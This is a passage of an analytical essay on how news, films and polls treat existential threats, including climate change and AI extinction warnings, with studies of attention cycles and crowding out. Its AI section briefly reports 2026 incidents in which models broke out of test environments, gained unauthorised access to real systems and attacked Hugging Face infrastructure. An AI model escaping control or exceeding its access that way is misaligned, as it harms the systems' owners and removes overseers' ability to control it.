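Surveys of people who saw *The Day After Tomorrow* give little support to the fear that disaster films make viewers fatalistic. Only about 10% of German viewers thought the film's main message was that nobody could do anything about climate change, and fewer than 5% of those in Norwich said there was no point in acting. The surveys give more support to the objection that exaggeration makes a real danger harder to believe. But both teams asked viewers about fatalism as they left a single film, so the results can't show what years of frightening news might do.

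Fatalism is common among the young. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed". Critics of doom often cite this figure, but the survey did not test whether news reports caused the fatalism. The most distressed respondents also tended to think their governments were failing to act.

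## Extinction warnings about artificial intelligence

Climate change entered the news through measurements and forecasts, while the idea that AI could end humanity appeared in fiction long before it became news. In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), for example, a military computer network starts a nuclear war against its makers. Most of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that the dominant stories about AI came from the imagination of science fiction writers, not from the real state of the technology. Since 2023, those warning of extinction have included the heads of the companies that build AI.

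### The open letter and the extinction statement

OpenAI, an American AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter in which it asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers.

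That year AI overtook nuclear war in Bleich and Star's count of newspaper articles about the apocalypse. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the subject also reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. In November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

The public's reaction is less clear. In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported that, after six years of tracking, the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival had suddenly risen. But many Americans were worried before the letter appeared. AI Impacts lists a Monmouth University poll from January 2023 in which 55% were worried about AI as an existential threat. On 3 April, less than two weeks after the letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov repeated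 the question in November, after the extinction statement and the summit, the figure was 43%.

The two countries may have reacted differently, but the polls also asked different questions. The British poll asked people to name the top threats, and answers to that question depend partly on what has been in the news. The American poll asked how concerned people were about one threat. The burst of publicity may have made people think of AI more readily without making them more afraid of it.

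### The warnings of 2025 and 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI far more capable than people would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like present methods. In the film *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, released the same year, an AI tries to seize the world's nuclear arsenals. For the documentary *The AI Doc* (2026), the director Daniel Roher, an expectant father, asked AI researchers and executives what future his child could expect.

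News coverage in 2026 relied more on employees and on real incidents. In February Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described researchers who had resigned or gone public with their fears. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. One model attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. In August OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this was possibly the first time a leading laboratory had publicly slowed a model for that reason. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving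 superintelligence".

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. It cited more than two dozen sources, who described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back, even at a cost.

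Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but without a survey the article can't show what share of employees have these doubts. The headlines went further than the reporting. Axios put "models too powerful to ever release" at the top of the page, although some of its sources expected a solution. TMZ, a celebrity-news site, covered the story the same day in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026). Raw Story, a political news site, ran it as *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026), a clear case of disaster framing.

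### What the polls asked

Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about AI in 2026. For *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered voters in May and June. A September poll for Politico led to headlines such as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed two weeks later.

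| Date | Poll | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| November 2023 | YouGov | Same | 43% |
| May–June 2026 | Jain | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| September 2026 | Politico | The risk that AI destroys humanity is at least moderate | 63% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

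The surveys worded their questions differently, so their results don't show that fear nearly tripled between June and September. Jain counted people who thought extinction likely, while Quinnipiac counted people who were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten survival. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably answer no to Jain and yes to Quinnipiac. Politico's 63% also includes many people who saw only a moderate risk. Only 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity.

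The best evidence of a change comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same incidents, so the news alone can't explain the gap. Partisanship might explain it, since President Trump's administration has favoured rapid AI development.

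Few people treated AI as a priority. Only 6% of Jain's respondents listed it among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but left AI off the list. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

### How much AI coverage concerns extinction

The largest content study of AI risks found that extinction was a minor theme. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these, 16,312 described at least one negative effect. The researchers used an AI model, GPT-4o, to sort the effects into categories, and an article could count in several.

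| Type of risk | Share of articles describing a negative effect |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risks therefore appeared in about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of all the AI articles collected. This figure may overstate how many discussed extinction, because the category also included loss of control leading to war. In a test, GPT-4o also put about 15% of the effects in a clearly wrong category.

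The share of articles mentioning existential risks was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and lowest in Africa. In North America it was 6.7%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned these risks in 9.1% of their articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8%. In Oceania the figure for right-leaning outlets was 23.1%, but they published so few of the articles there that a handful could have produced it. The percentages reported for those outlets are consistent with a total of only 13 articles.

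*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, examined news coverage in six countries. A broader category, covering failures and limitations of AI systems as well as dangerous abilities, appeared in about a fifth of articles in Israel and the United States. Left-leaning American outlets tended to write about what AI did badly, such as chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about systems that might become able to cause mass harm or extinction. The researchers gave examples of this difference but did not count how often it occurred.

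Both studies used only articles that were free to read online and stopped in October 2024. They can't show how coverage changed after the incidents of 2026.

### The distraction objection

Critics have argued since 2023 that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, misinformation and abusive fake images. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee also thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out catastrophe. The article also criticises wealthy countries for worrying about future suffering while ignoring what people in poorer countries suffer now.

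*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the objection into steps. One version runs as follows:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. If it does, it distracts people from addressing present harms.
3. So talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

Both premises are open to doubt. ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which then increased concern about extinction. More investment also needn't reduce attention to present harms, and might even increase it. Another version of the objection is that extinction talk gives technology executives prominence, which they use to argue against regulation. This could distract policymakers, but the executives might be prominent anyway because they run such large companies.

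The objection can also refer to several kinds of attention. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, but a reader can worry about two things at once. In the content studies, articles about societal risks outnumbered those about existential risks by seven to one, which is some evidence against a distraction in the news. The studies can't rule one out, because nobody knows what newspapers would have printed without the extinction warnings.

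### Testing the objection on readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction headlines make readers less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. Nobody took part twice. They recruited participants from Prolific, a pool of paid volunteers, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

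Each participant saw five headlines with opening text, all about existential risks, all about immediate risks or all about benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI on up to three measures:

- *Capability:* how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it.
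- *Likelihood:* how likely the outcome was within ten years.
- *Impact:* how significant it would be if it happened.

Existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms. If the distraction objection were right about readers, most of these changes should be negative. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

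| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only result that fits the objection came from Study 2, where people who read existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This effect did not recur in the larger Study 3. In every Study 3 group, participants also thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so.

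This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines crowd out other worries. It doesn't show what years of coverage might do, and a rating scale lets people score every concern highly without choosing between them. Participants also rated the impact of existential outcomes about the same as that of immediate harms, which is odd if they were picturing human extinction. They may not have used the scale to compare the size of the harms.

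The experiments also can't show whether extinction warnings affect funding and regulation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Testing that would require studying budgets and laws.

### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, for 35 minutes, and then took audience questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after.

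The main question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies proceeded "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the shift. People chose from seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, 40–60% and 60–80%, so a move of one range by the middle person raises the median 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher one the second time and 6 gave a lower one.

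| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The 70% also assumes that nobody restrains the companies, so it is not a forecast. If someone thought that government intervention and unimpeded development were equally likely, and put the risk at 10% with intervention and 70% without it, their overall estimate would be 40% (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 70%).

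People who attend a weekday evening lecture with this title are not typical of the public. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. AI researchers who were asked a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave a median answer of 5%. So neither the 50% nor the 70% is good evidence of what most people believe.

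Although the audience was self-selected, the survey could still measure change because it compared each person's second answer with their first. The increase suggests that an hour of argument can persuade some people who are already interested, especially newcomers, but it can't show that the same talk would persuade people who would never have come. There was no comparison group, and people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, though the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares did not check whether the change lasted, and both took part in the event they studied.

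Filmgoers in Norwich and Germany, by contrast, thought climate change was less likely after watching *The Day After Tomorrow* than they had before. The two audiences' estimates may have moved in opposite directions because the Harvard audience heard an explicit case that disaster was likely, with replies to objections, while the filmgoers were expected to believe in an instant ice age.

### Whether extinction messages mobilise people

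Persuading people that a danger is real may not make them act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction messages fail to mobilise the public because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience. They recommend talking about jobs and children. They also note that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

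A study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Existential risk ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract reports that it came last in every demographic group.

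The method ranks the themes, so one has to come last even if people find all of them compelling. Extinction was a weaker theme than jobs, at least in these wordings, but it may still persuade some people. Choosing a message in a survey is also easier than contacting a politician. The researchers work for campaign and policy groups, and they wrote before the incidents of 2026.

They treat *The Day After* as an exception, a film that changed opinion and policy because people in 1983 remembered Hiroshima and the Second World War. But the surveys from 1983 found no change in what viewers wanted the government to do, so the film may not have been an exception. Events in 2026 fit their main argument better. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI had become a central issue in the November midterm elections because of electricity bills and jobs, though safety fears were also growing.

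### When the developers give the warnings

Many of the loudest warnings about AI come from the companies building it and their employees, whereas the astronomers who warned about asteroids had no part in creating the threat. The closest precedent is nuclear weapons, since scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. But those scientists were not selling bombs. AI companies compete for customers and investors, and when they warn that their product could overpower humanity, they also advertise how powerful it is.

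Marketing is a poor explanation for much of what happened in 2026, when Coxon gave up a job and OpenAI delayed a product it wanted to sell. Fortune quoted another insider who said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. The public seems to take the danger seriously without trusting the executives who warn of it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and about the same share were concerned about human survival.

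The hazard is also changing much faster than the others. The chance of an asteroid impact is practically the same from one year to the next, so a surge in coverage must have some other cause. AI systems in late 2026 can do far more than those of 2023. Mills notes that an unreleased Anthropic model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open for more than 150 years, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) describes the company's own assessment that the dangers had grown. The attack on Hugging Face was a signal event because it showed that a developer could lose control of a model during a test. But breaking into a company's computers is far less serious than ending humanity, and the attack did not show how likely extinction is. Some of the rise in concern since 2023 may be a response to more alarming coverage and some to more dangerous systems, and the polls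 can't separate the two.

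## Why coverage of a threat rises and falls

Coverage of AI may have grown because the danger grew, because incidents gave reporters something new to write about, or because news organisations followed one another. Every case since 1945 has the same three possible explanations. A single case is seldom enough to tell them apart, because several things usually change at once, but comparing cases can show which explanations are incomplete.

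### Real changes and trigger events

Coverage of a threat can rise or fall independently of the size of the hazard. American coverage of AIDS fell after 1987 while deaths tripled, and asteroids made headlines around the world in March 1998 although the chance of an impact had not changed. Coverage of nuclear war in 2022 followed the risk more closely, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably made escalation more likely. Coverage of AI may also have followed the risk, because the systems have become much more capable since 2023.

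Trigger events explain sudden jumps in coverage better than gradual changes in danger do. Rock Hudson's illness and the mistaken warning about asteroid 1997 XF11 each gave reporters a date and a story. But an event's importance to scientists doesn't reliably predict how much coverage it gets. The identification of the AIDS virus, for example, produced no comparable surge. Waves can also build without a trigger, as fear of nuclear war in the early 1980s did over several years.

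### Novelty and Downs's three conditions

Novelty explains the speed of many declines, such as the fall in swine flu coverage months before most of the deaths. Climate change is the main exception, because its coverage reached a record in 2021, more than three decades after it became a major news story. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, noted that theories of how social problems become public issues mainly describe a brief initial burst of coverage. They explain less about why some issues stay in the news for years.

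Downs's issue-attention cycle is the best known of these theories. Downs thought it applies best to problems that hurt only a minority, have causes that benefit many people, and are not exciting. The table shows which of these conditions each of the main existential threats meets, though some of the entries are debatable.

| Threat | Does only a minority suffer? | Do its causes benefit many people? | Is it unexciting? |
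|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Nobody until it happens, then nearly everybody | Perhaps, if the weapons deter attacks | No |
| AIDS in the United States | Yes | Mostly not | Partly, by the 1990s |
| Asteroids and supervolcanoes | Nobody until it happens, then nearly everybody | No | No |
| Pandemic flu | Many fall ill, few die | A little, through travel and livestock farming | Between outbreaks |
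| Climate change | For a long time, in rich countries | Yes | Mostly, except during disasters |
| Extinction from AI | Nobody until it happens, then everybody | Yes | No |

Threats to everyone mostly don't meet Downs's first and third conditions, yet coverage of them still fades. The reason may be one Downs gave for the first condition, that most people do not suffer directly enough from such problems to keep their attention on them. This applies even more strongly to a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, which causes no suffering between scares.

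The conditions are also a poor guide to which threats will follow the cycle. Climate change meets them best but fits the cycle worst, because its coverage has peaked several times, sometimes higher than before. AIDS fits the second condition badly, but its coverage surged and then declined for years while the epidemic continued. Six threats are too few to refute a tendency, and Downs proposed this one for American domestic problems and allowed for exceptions. He expected interest in the environment to fade more slowly than interest in other issues, partly because pollution threatened almost everyone.

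Support for the environmental movement fell quickly at first. In research at Michigan State University, Kenneth Hornback found that 16.6% of the public leaned towards the movement in 1970 but only 9.8% did in 1972. The share leaning against it barely changed, from 13.0% to 12.3%. This suggests that people lost interest more than they changed sides.

### What government does after attention fades

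Peters and Hogwood used records of government activity to test Downs's claim that attention settles at a higher level after the cycle than before it. They used the US federal government's official manual to identify 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 when the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted these by policy area and decade. Where they could compare activity before and after the peak decade, it averaged 66% higher afterwards.

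This figure probably overstates the difference, because the "decades" vary in length. Their 1930s begin in 1933 and their 1970s run to mid-1982, so the later period has more time to accumulate changes. The table converts their counts into rates for the five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s.

| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per ten years before the peak | Changes per ten years after it |
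|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 19 | 46 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 10 | 15 |
| Housing | 1940s | 23 | 15 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 10 | 20 |
| Transport | 1960s | 22 | 18 |

Activity rose in three areas and fell in two, so government activity often outlasts attention but does not always do so.

Peters and Hogwood also compared government activity with answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, public concern and government reorganisation peaked in the same decade. In four, including the environment, reorganisation peaked in the following decade, and in welfare it peaked earlier. The movement that Hornback studied was losing supporters by 1972, but federal environmental activity rose from 11 changes in the 1960s to 22 in the 1970s.

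Responses to existential threats also vary in whether they outlast the news coverage. NASA kept searching for asteroids long after the headlines of 1998, but the US government never replaced most of the masks it distributed during the swine flu pandemic. A new agency or programme has staff and a budget to defend, while a stockpile can run down unnoticed.

Peters and Hogwood add that wars and energy crises don't follow Downs's pattern, because they don't go away when people become bored. They give the Second World War as an example. COVID-19 was similar while it kept schools closed and hospitals full.

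### Competition for limited space

In 1988 the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk proposed a different model, in which social problems compete for attention in public arenas such as newspapers, legislatures and films. Each arena has a finite "carrying capacity", which *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* describes as column space in newspapers and air time in television news. If a war takes up 15 minutes of a 22-minute news programme, every other subject must share the remaining seven. An issue can therefore lose coverage even when neither the problem nor the public's interest in it has changed.

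This differs from Downs's account, in which people tire of an issue before a newer one takes its place. Hilgartner and Bosk also thought that a problem needs a supply of fresh drama to keep its place, and that attention in one arena can spread to others. A congressional hearing may lead to news stories, which may give a producer the idea for a film. According to a passage quoted in *Celebrity status*, a few problems achieve "celebrity status", a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists work to keep them in public view, and most get almost none.

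The internet has loosened the limit on coverage without removing it. A website can always add another page, and *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* argues that blogs could change how people draw attention to social problems. But newsrooms still have a limited number of reporters, and readers have limited time.

The clearest evidence that subjects compete for coverage comes from COVID-19, which pushed other health subjects out of the news. Competition explains the decline of AIDS coverage less well, because that decline lasted more than a decade and no single obvious rival took its place.

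### Two decades of American risk news

Most studies of coverage search for the name of a chosen threat, so they can't show what else was in the news. In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) searched for the language of risk instead. They collected articles published by 17 national American outlets between January 2000 and July 2021 that contained the word "risk" and at least one related term, such as "threat", "harm" or "safety". Removing duplicates and irrelevant material left 271,854 articles.

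They used software that groups articles by the words that tend to occur together. It produced 32 usable topics, which the researchers combined into seven categories. They then looked for signal events in five steps:

1. They adjusted each category's daily count for seasonal patterns and long-term trends, so that a routine rise in health news every winter would not count as an event.
2. They used a statistical test to find days with abnormally high coverage, and found 237 across the categories.
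3. They kept only cases with at least two such days within 30 days.
4. They read the articles from those days to check that they concerned the same event.
5. They required at least 15 stories about the event on each day, or nearly one per outlet.

Fourteen events passed.

| Category | Share of risk news | Signal events |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic affairs | 31% | COVID-19's effects on daily life |
| Health | 17% | Withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx; COVID-19 outbreak; efforts to stop its spread; COVID-19 vaccines |
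| Entertainment | 14% | COVID-19's effects on sport and entertainment |
| Business | 13% | Financial crisis |
| Geopolitics | 13% | Iraq war; tension with North Korea; withdrawal from Afghanistan |
| Environment | 6% | Hurricane Katrina; Fukushima nuclear accident; 2017 hurricane season |
| Technology | 6% | Loss of the space shuttle Columbia |

The 14 events received an average of 40 days of coverage. Coverage of COVID-19's disruption of sport and entertainment lasted 169 days, while coverage of the tension with North Korea, mainly over its new weapons, lasted two. Together, the events accounted for only about 3% of the articles, so most news about risk concerns more ordinary dangers.

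Swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 were visible in the data but did not qualify as signal events, and climate change produced none of its own. This is partly because the method's first step removes gradual growth and its last step favours subjects that already get a lot of coverage. The September 11 attacks are not listed as a separate event either, although Bryce and colleagues trace one of the two largest surges to them. Reporters describing an attack that had already happened may have had little reason to use the word "risk".

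The largest surges in coverage spread from one category to another. After September 11, coverage of air safety rose by 290%, and attention then moved to the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The surge during COVID-19 spread further. Risk news as a whole rose by 72%, with articles about job security up 255% and children's education up 216%, while coverage of women's health and of medical subjects such as the opioid crisis fell. Bryce and colleagues call this fall "crowding out" and believe they were the first to demonstrate it with data.

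Opioids and women's health lost ground while the total amount of risk news was growing, so risk news has no fixed capacity and can take space from subjects unrelated to danger. Part of the 72%, however, reflects a change in vocabulary. An article about the coming football season would seldom have counted as risk news in 2019, but a similar article in 2020 probably discussed the risk of infection.

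### How copying produces bursts

Competition for space explains why some stories lose out, but not why coverage so often jumps within a day or two. Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave's *Two Faces of Media Attention* defines a "media storm" as a sudden surge in coverage that stays high for a sustained period. One likely cause is that journalists watch one another. An editor who sees a story on every other front page has a reason to run it, and may have to explain leaving it out.

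In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how imitation of this kind can let small differences decide the outcome. Suppose ten newsrooms receive the same report about an asteroid. The first will publish regardless of what the others do. The second will publish if one other has, the third if two others have, and so on up to the tenth. All ten will publish, each one prompting the next. But if the second newsroom is slightly more cautious and waits for two others, only the first will publish, even though the asteroid and the other nine newsrooms are the same.

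In *When it Rains, it Pours*, Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2023) looked for evidence of copying in 4.2 million online articles from 815 outlets, published between April 2020 and December 2021. They counted a story as a media storm if it lasted at least a week and at least five outlets had each given it 3% or more of their coverage over three days. They found 98 storms, which on average lasted 15 days and involved 76 outlets. Coverage most often peaked on the first day. The exceptions were mainly stories with a date editors could anticipate, such as a verdict or an election.

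One of two mechanisms the researchers tested is that editors lower their standards for related stories once a subject becomes big news. When a media storm began, the share of articles on its broader topic rose by up to 1.6 percentage points in the outlets that covered it. The rise was still 1.1 points after excluding articles about the storm itself. This resembles the summer of 2002, when newspapers that had been through the 1998 scare and two films treated an asteroid that barely registered on the Torino scale as a serious danger.

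The other mechanism is copying between outlets. Litterer and colleagues counted one outlet as influencing another if it had covered a media storm in the two days before the other's first article on it. No single outlet consistently led, but national outlets with a good record for accuracy tended to publish before local ones. This is at best suggestive of copying, because two newsrooms that respond separately to the same event can also publish within two days of each other, and the faster one will appear to lead. The researchers acknowledge that their results are correlational. Their method also filtered out very common names, so it missed the murder of George Floyd, one of the largest stories of the period.

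In these cases too, news outlets did not always imitate one another. The San Francisco Chronicle had a full-time AIDS reporter in 1982, but the national newspapers did not follow its example.

### Film cycles

Film studios also copy one another, though a film takes years to make. *Airport* (1970) began a run of disaster films that included *The Poseidon Adventure* and *The Towering Inferno*. The run ended around 1980 after several expensive failures, including *Meteor* (1979), about an asteroid fragment heading for Earth. Another run in the late 1990s included two volcano films in 1997 and the two impact films of 1998. Studios often learn about a rival's project while developing their own, so similar films can come out within weeks of each other.

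The film scholar Amanda Ann Klein argues in *American Film Cycles* (2011) that studios repeat a formula for as long as it makes money, and that most cycles last only five to ten years. The audience's loss of interest is similar to the boredom Downs described, except that producers can measure it in ticket sales. A threat can therefore disappear from cinemas because the last film about it lost money.

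A successful disaster film does not always lead to imitations. *The Day After Tomorrow* earned more than $500 million worldwide, but no comparable run of expensive films about global warming followed. Its director, Roland Emmerich, made another film about global catastrophe, *2012* (2009), but in that film particles from the sun cause the destruction.

Films take so long to make that their timing often doesn't follow the news. The impact films of 1998 and *The Day After* were all under way before the waves of alarm that preceded their release. The news can help sell a film that is about to come out, but it usually isn't the reason a studio made it.

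### Advocates, institutions and audiences

Organised groups can keep a threat in the news between events. Climate change has annual conferences and regular scientific assessments, which give editors a reason to return to a subject that changes slowly. International conferences did the same for AIDS. The organisers of the 1983 nuclear winter campaign hired a public relations firm. Stefan Geiß, who studied crisis coverage in *The Times* of London from 1785 onward, thinks pressure groups help explain why newspapers now describe so many more things as crises. According to Norwegian SciTech News, he argues that these groups have become more numerous and professional, and that each benefits if the public sees its subject as a crisis.

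Advocates do not always win coverage. The New York Times ignored the AIDS benefit at Madison Square Garden in 1983. Volcanologists have argued for years, with little effect, that large eruptions deserve more attention than asteroids. Influence with editors seems to matter more than a good case.

Audience demand is easiest to see in entertainment, as when people rediscovered *Contagion* in early 2020. It is harder to see in news, where coverage of AIDS in the 1990s and of climate change in 2026 fell much faster than public concern did. But people can worry about a problem without wanting to read another article about it, so editors may have judged their readers correctly in both cases.

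### Limited space and limited worry

People, like newspapers, may have room for only a few threats at a time. In 2006 the psychologist Elke Weber called this hypothesis, that more worry about one danger leaves less for others, the finite pool of worry. Part of the evidence came from farmers in Argentina, who worried less about politics after a forecast made them worry more about the weather, though the political situation had not changed.

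News outlets have limited space and airtime, so a minute spent on one story can't go to another. People's total worry doesn't have to stay fixed in the same way. Someone who starts to fear a pandemic may worry less about the climate, but may just as easily become more anxious about everything.

COVID-19 provided an unusually good test because worry about a new danger rose suddenly in almost every country. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed British residents about climate change in April 2019, questioned 1,858 of them again in June 2020, and found little evidence that concern had declined. The respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19. In the United States, about two-thirds of people polled by Yale in April 2020 said they were worried about global warming, a similar share to the previous autumn.

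Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh reached the opposite conclusion from Twitter posts between 2019 and 2021. On days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, people posted less about climate change, and their posts about it expressed less fear and anger. Smirnov and Hsieh took this as support for a finite pool of worry. But a post mainly measures what someone is paying attention to that day, and a person who spends an evening reading about hospitals may post nothing about climate change and still be just as worried about it.

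In 2023, Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues tried to separate attention from worry, using social media and surveys. They found that attention to COVID-19 reduced attention to climate change, but that worry about one did not reduce worry about the other. People who became more worried about the pandemic tended to become more worried about the climate too. Weber had proposed the hypothesis they were testing, which makes the negative result more convincing.

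Headlines about extinction from AI also generally did not make readers less concerned about its present harms. In Norwich, people leaving *The Day After Tomorrow* were more concerned about radioactive waste, a subject the film did not cover. People's capacity for worry may still be limited over longer periods, or when they must choose what to do about a threat. But the pandemic results suggest that a new threat reduces airtime and conversation about older ones long before it reduces people's concern about them.

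### Does coverage lead public concern or follow it?

Researchers have often used news coverage as a proxy for public attention. Michelle Wolfe and co-authors criticise earlier policy scholars for assuming that the two match. Even when they do, that does not show which came first.

An early study, published in 1973 by the communication researcher G. Ray Funkhouser, suggested that public concern follows news coverage more closely than it follows events. Funkhouser compared American news magazines with Gallup polls and official statistics for the 1960s. The public's ranking of issues closely matched the amount of coverage, with a correlation of +0.78. But coverage of the Vietnam War, student protests and urban riots peaked a year or two before the events did. If people had formed their priorities from events alone, their concern should have peaked later.

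The strongest evidence that news coverage prompts public discussion comes from an experiment by Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White, published in *Science* in 2017. They recruited 48 American news outlets, most of them small. A few outlets at a time published articles on a broad subject, such as immigration or climate, in whichever of two weeks the researchers had picked at random. Twitter posts about the subject rose by about 20% on the first day. Because the timing was random, outside events and existing public interest cannot easily explain the rise. Even small newsrooms can therefore get people discussing a subject, though the experiment did not measure whether people became more afraid.

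Boydstun and colleagues found that online searches also respond strongly to media storms. Searches are weaker evidence of whether coverage drives public interest or follows it, because a major event prompts both articles and searches at the same time.

Public concern sometimes changes before coverage does. Americans' expectations of nuclear war were already falling when ABC broadcast *The Day After*, and their worry about climate change fell a year before coverage did. Both cases fit Wlezien and Soroka's view that the media reflect opinion more than they direct it.

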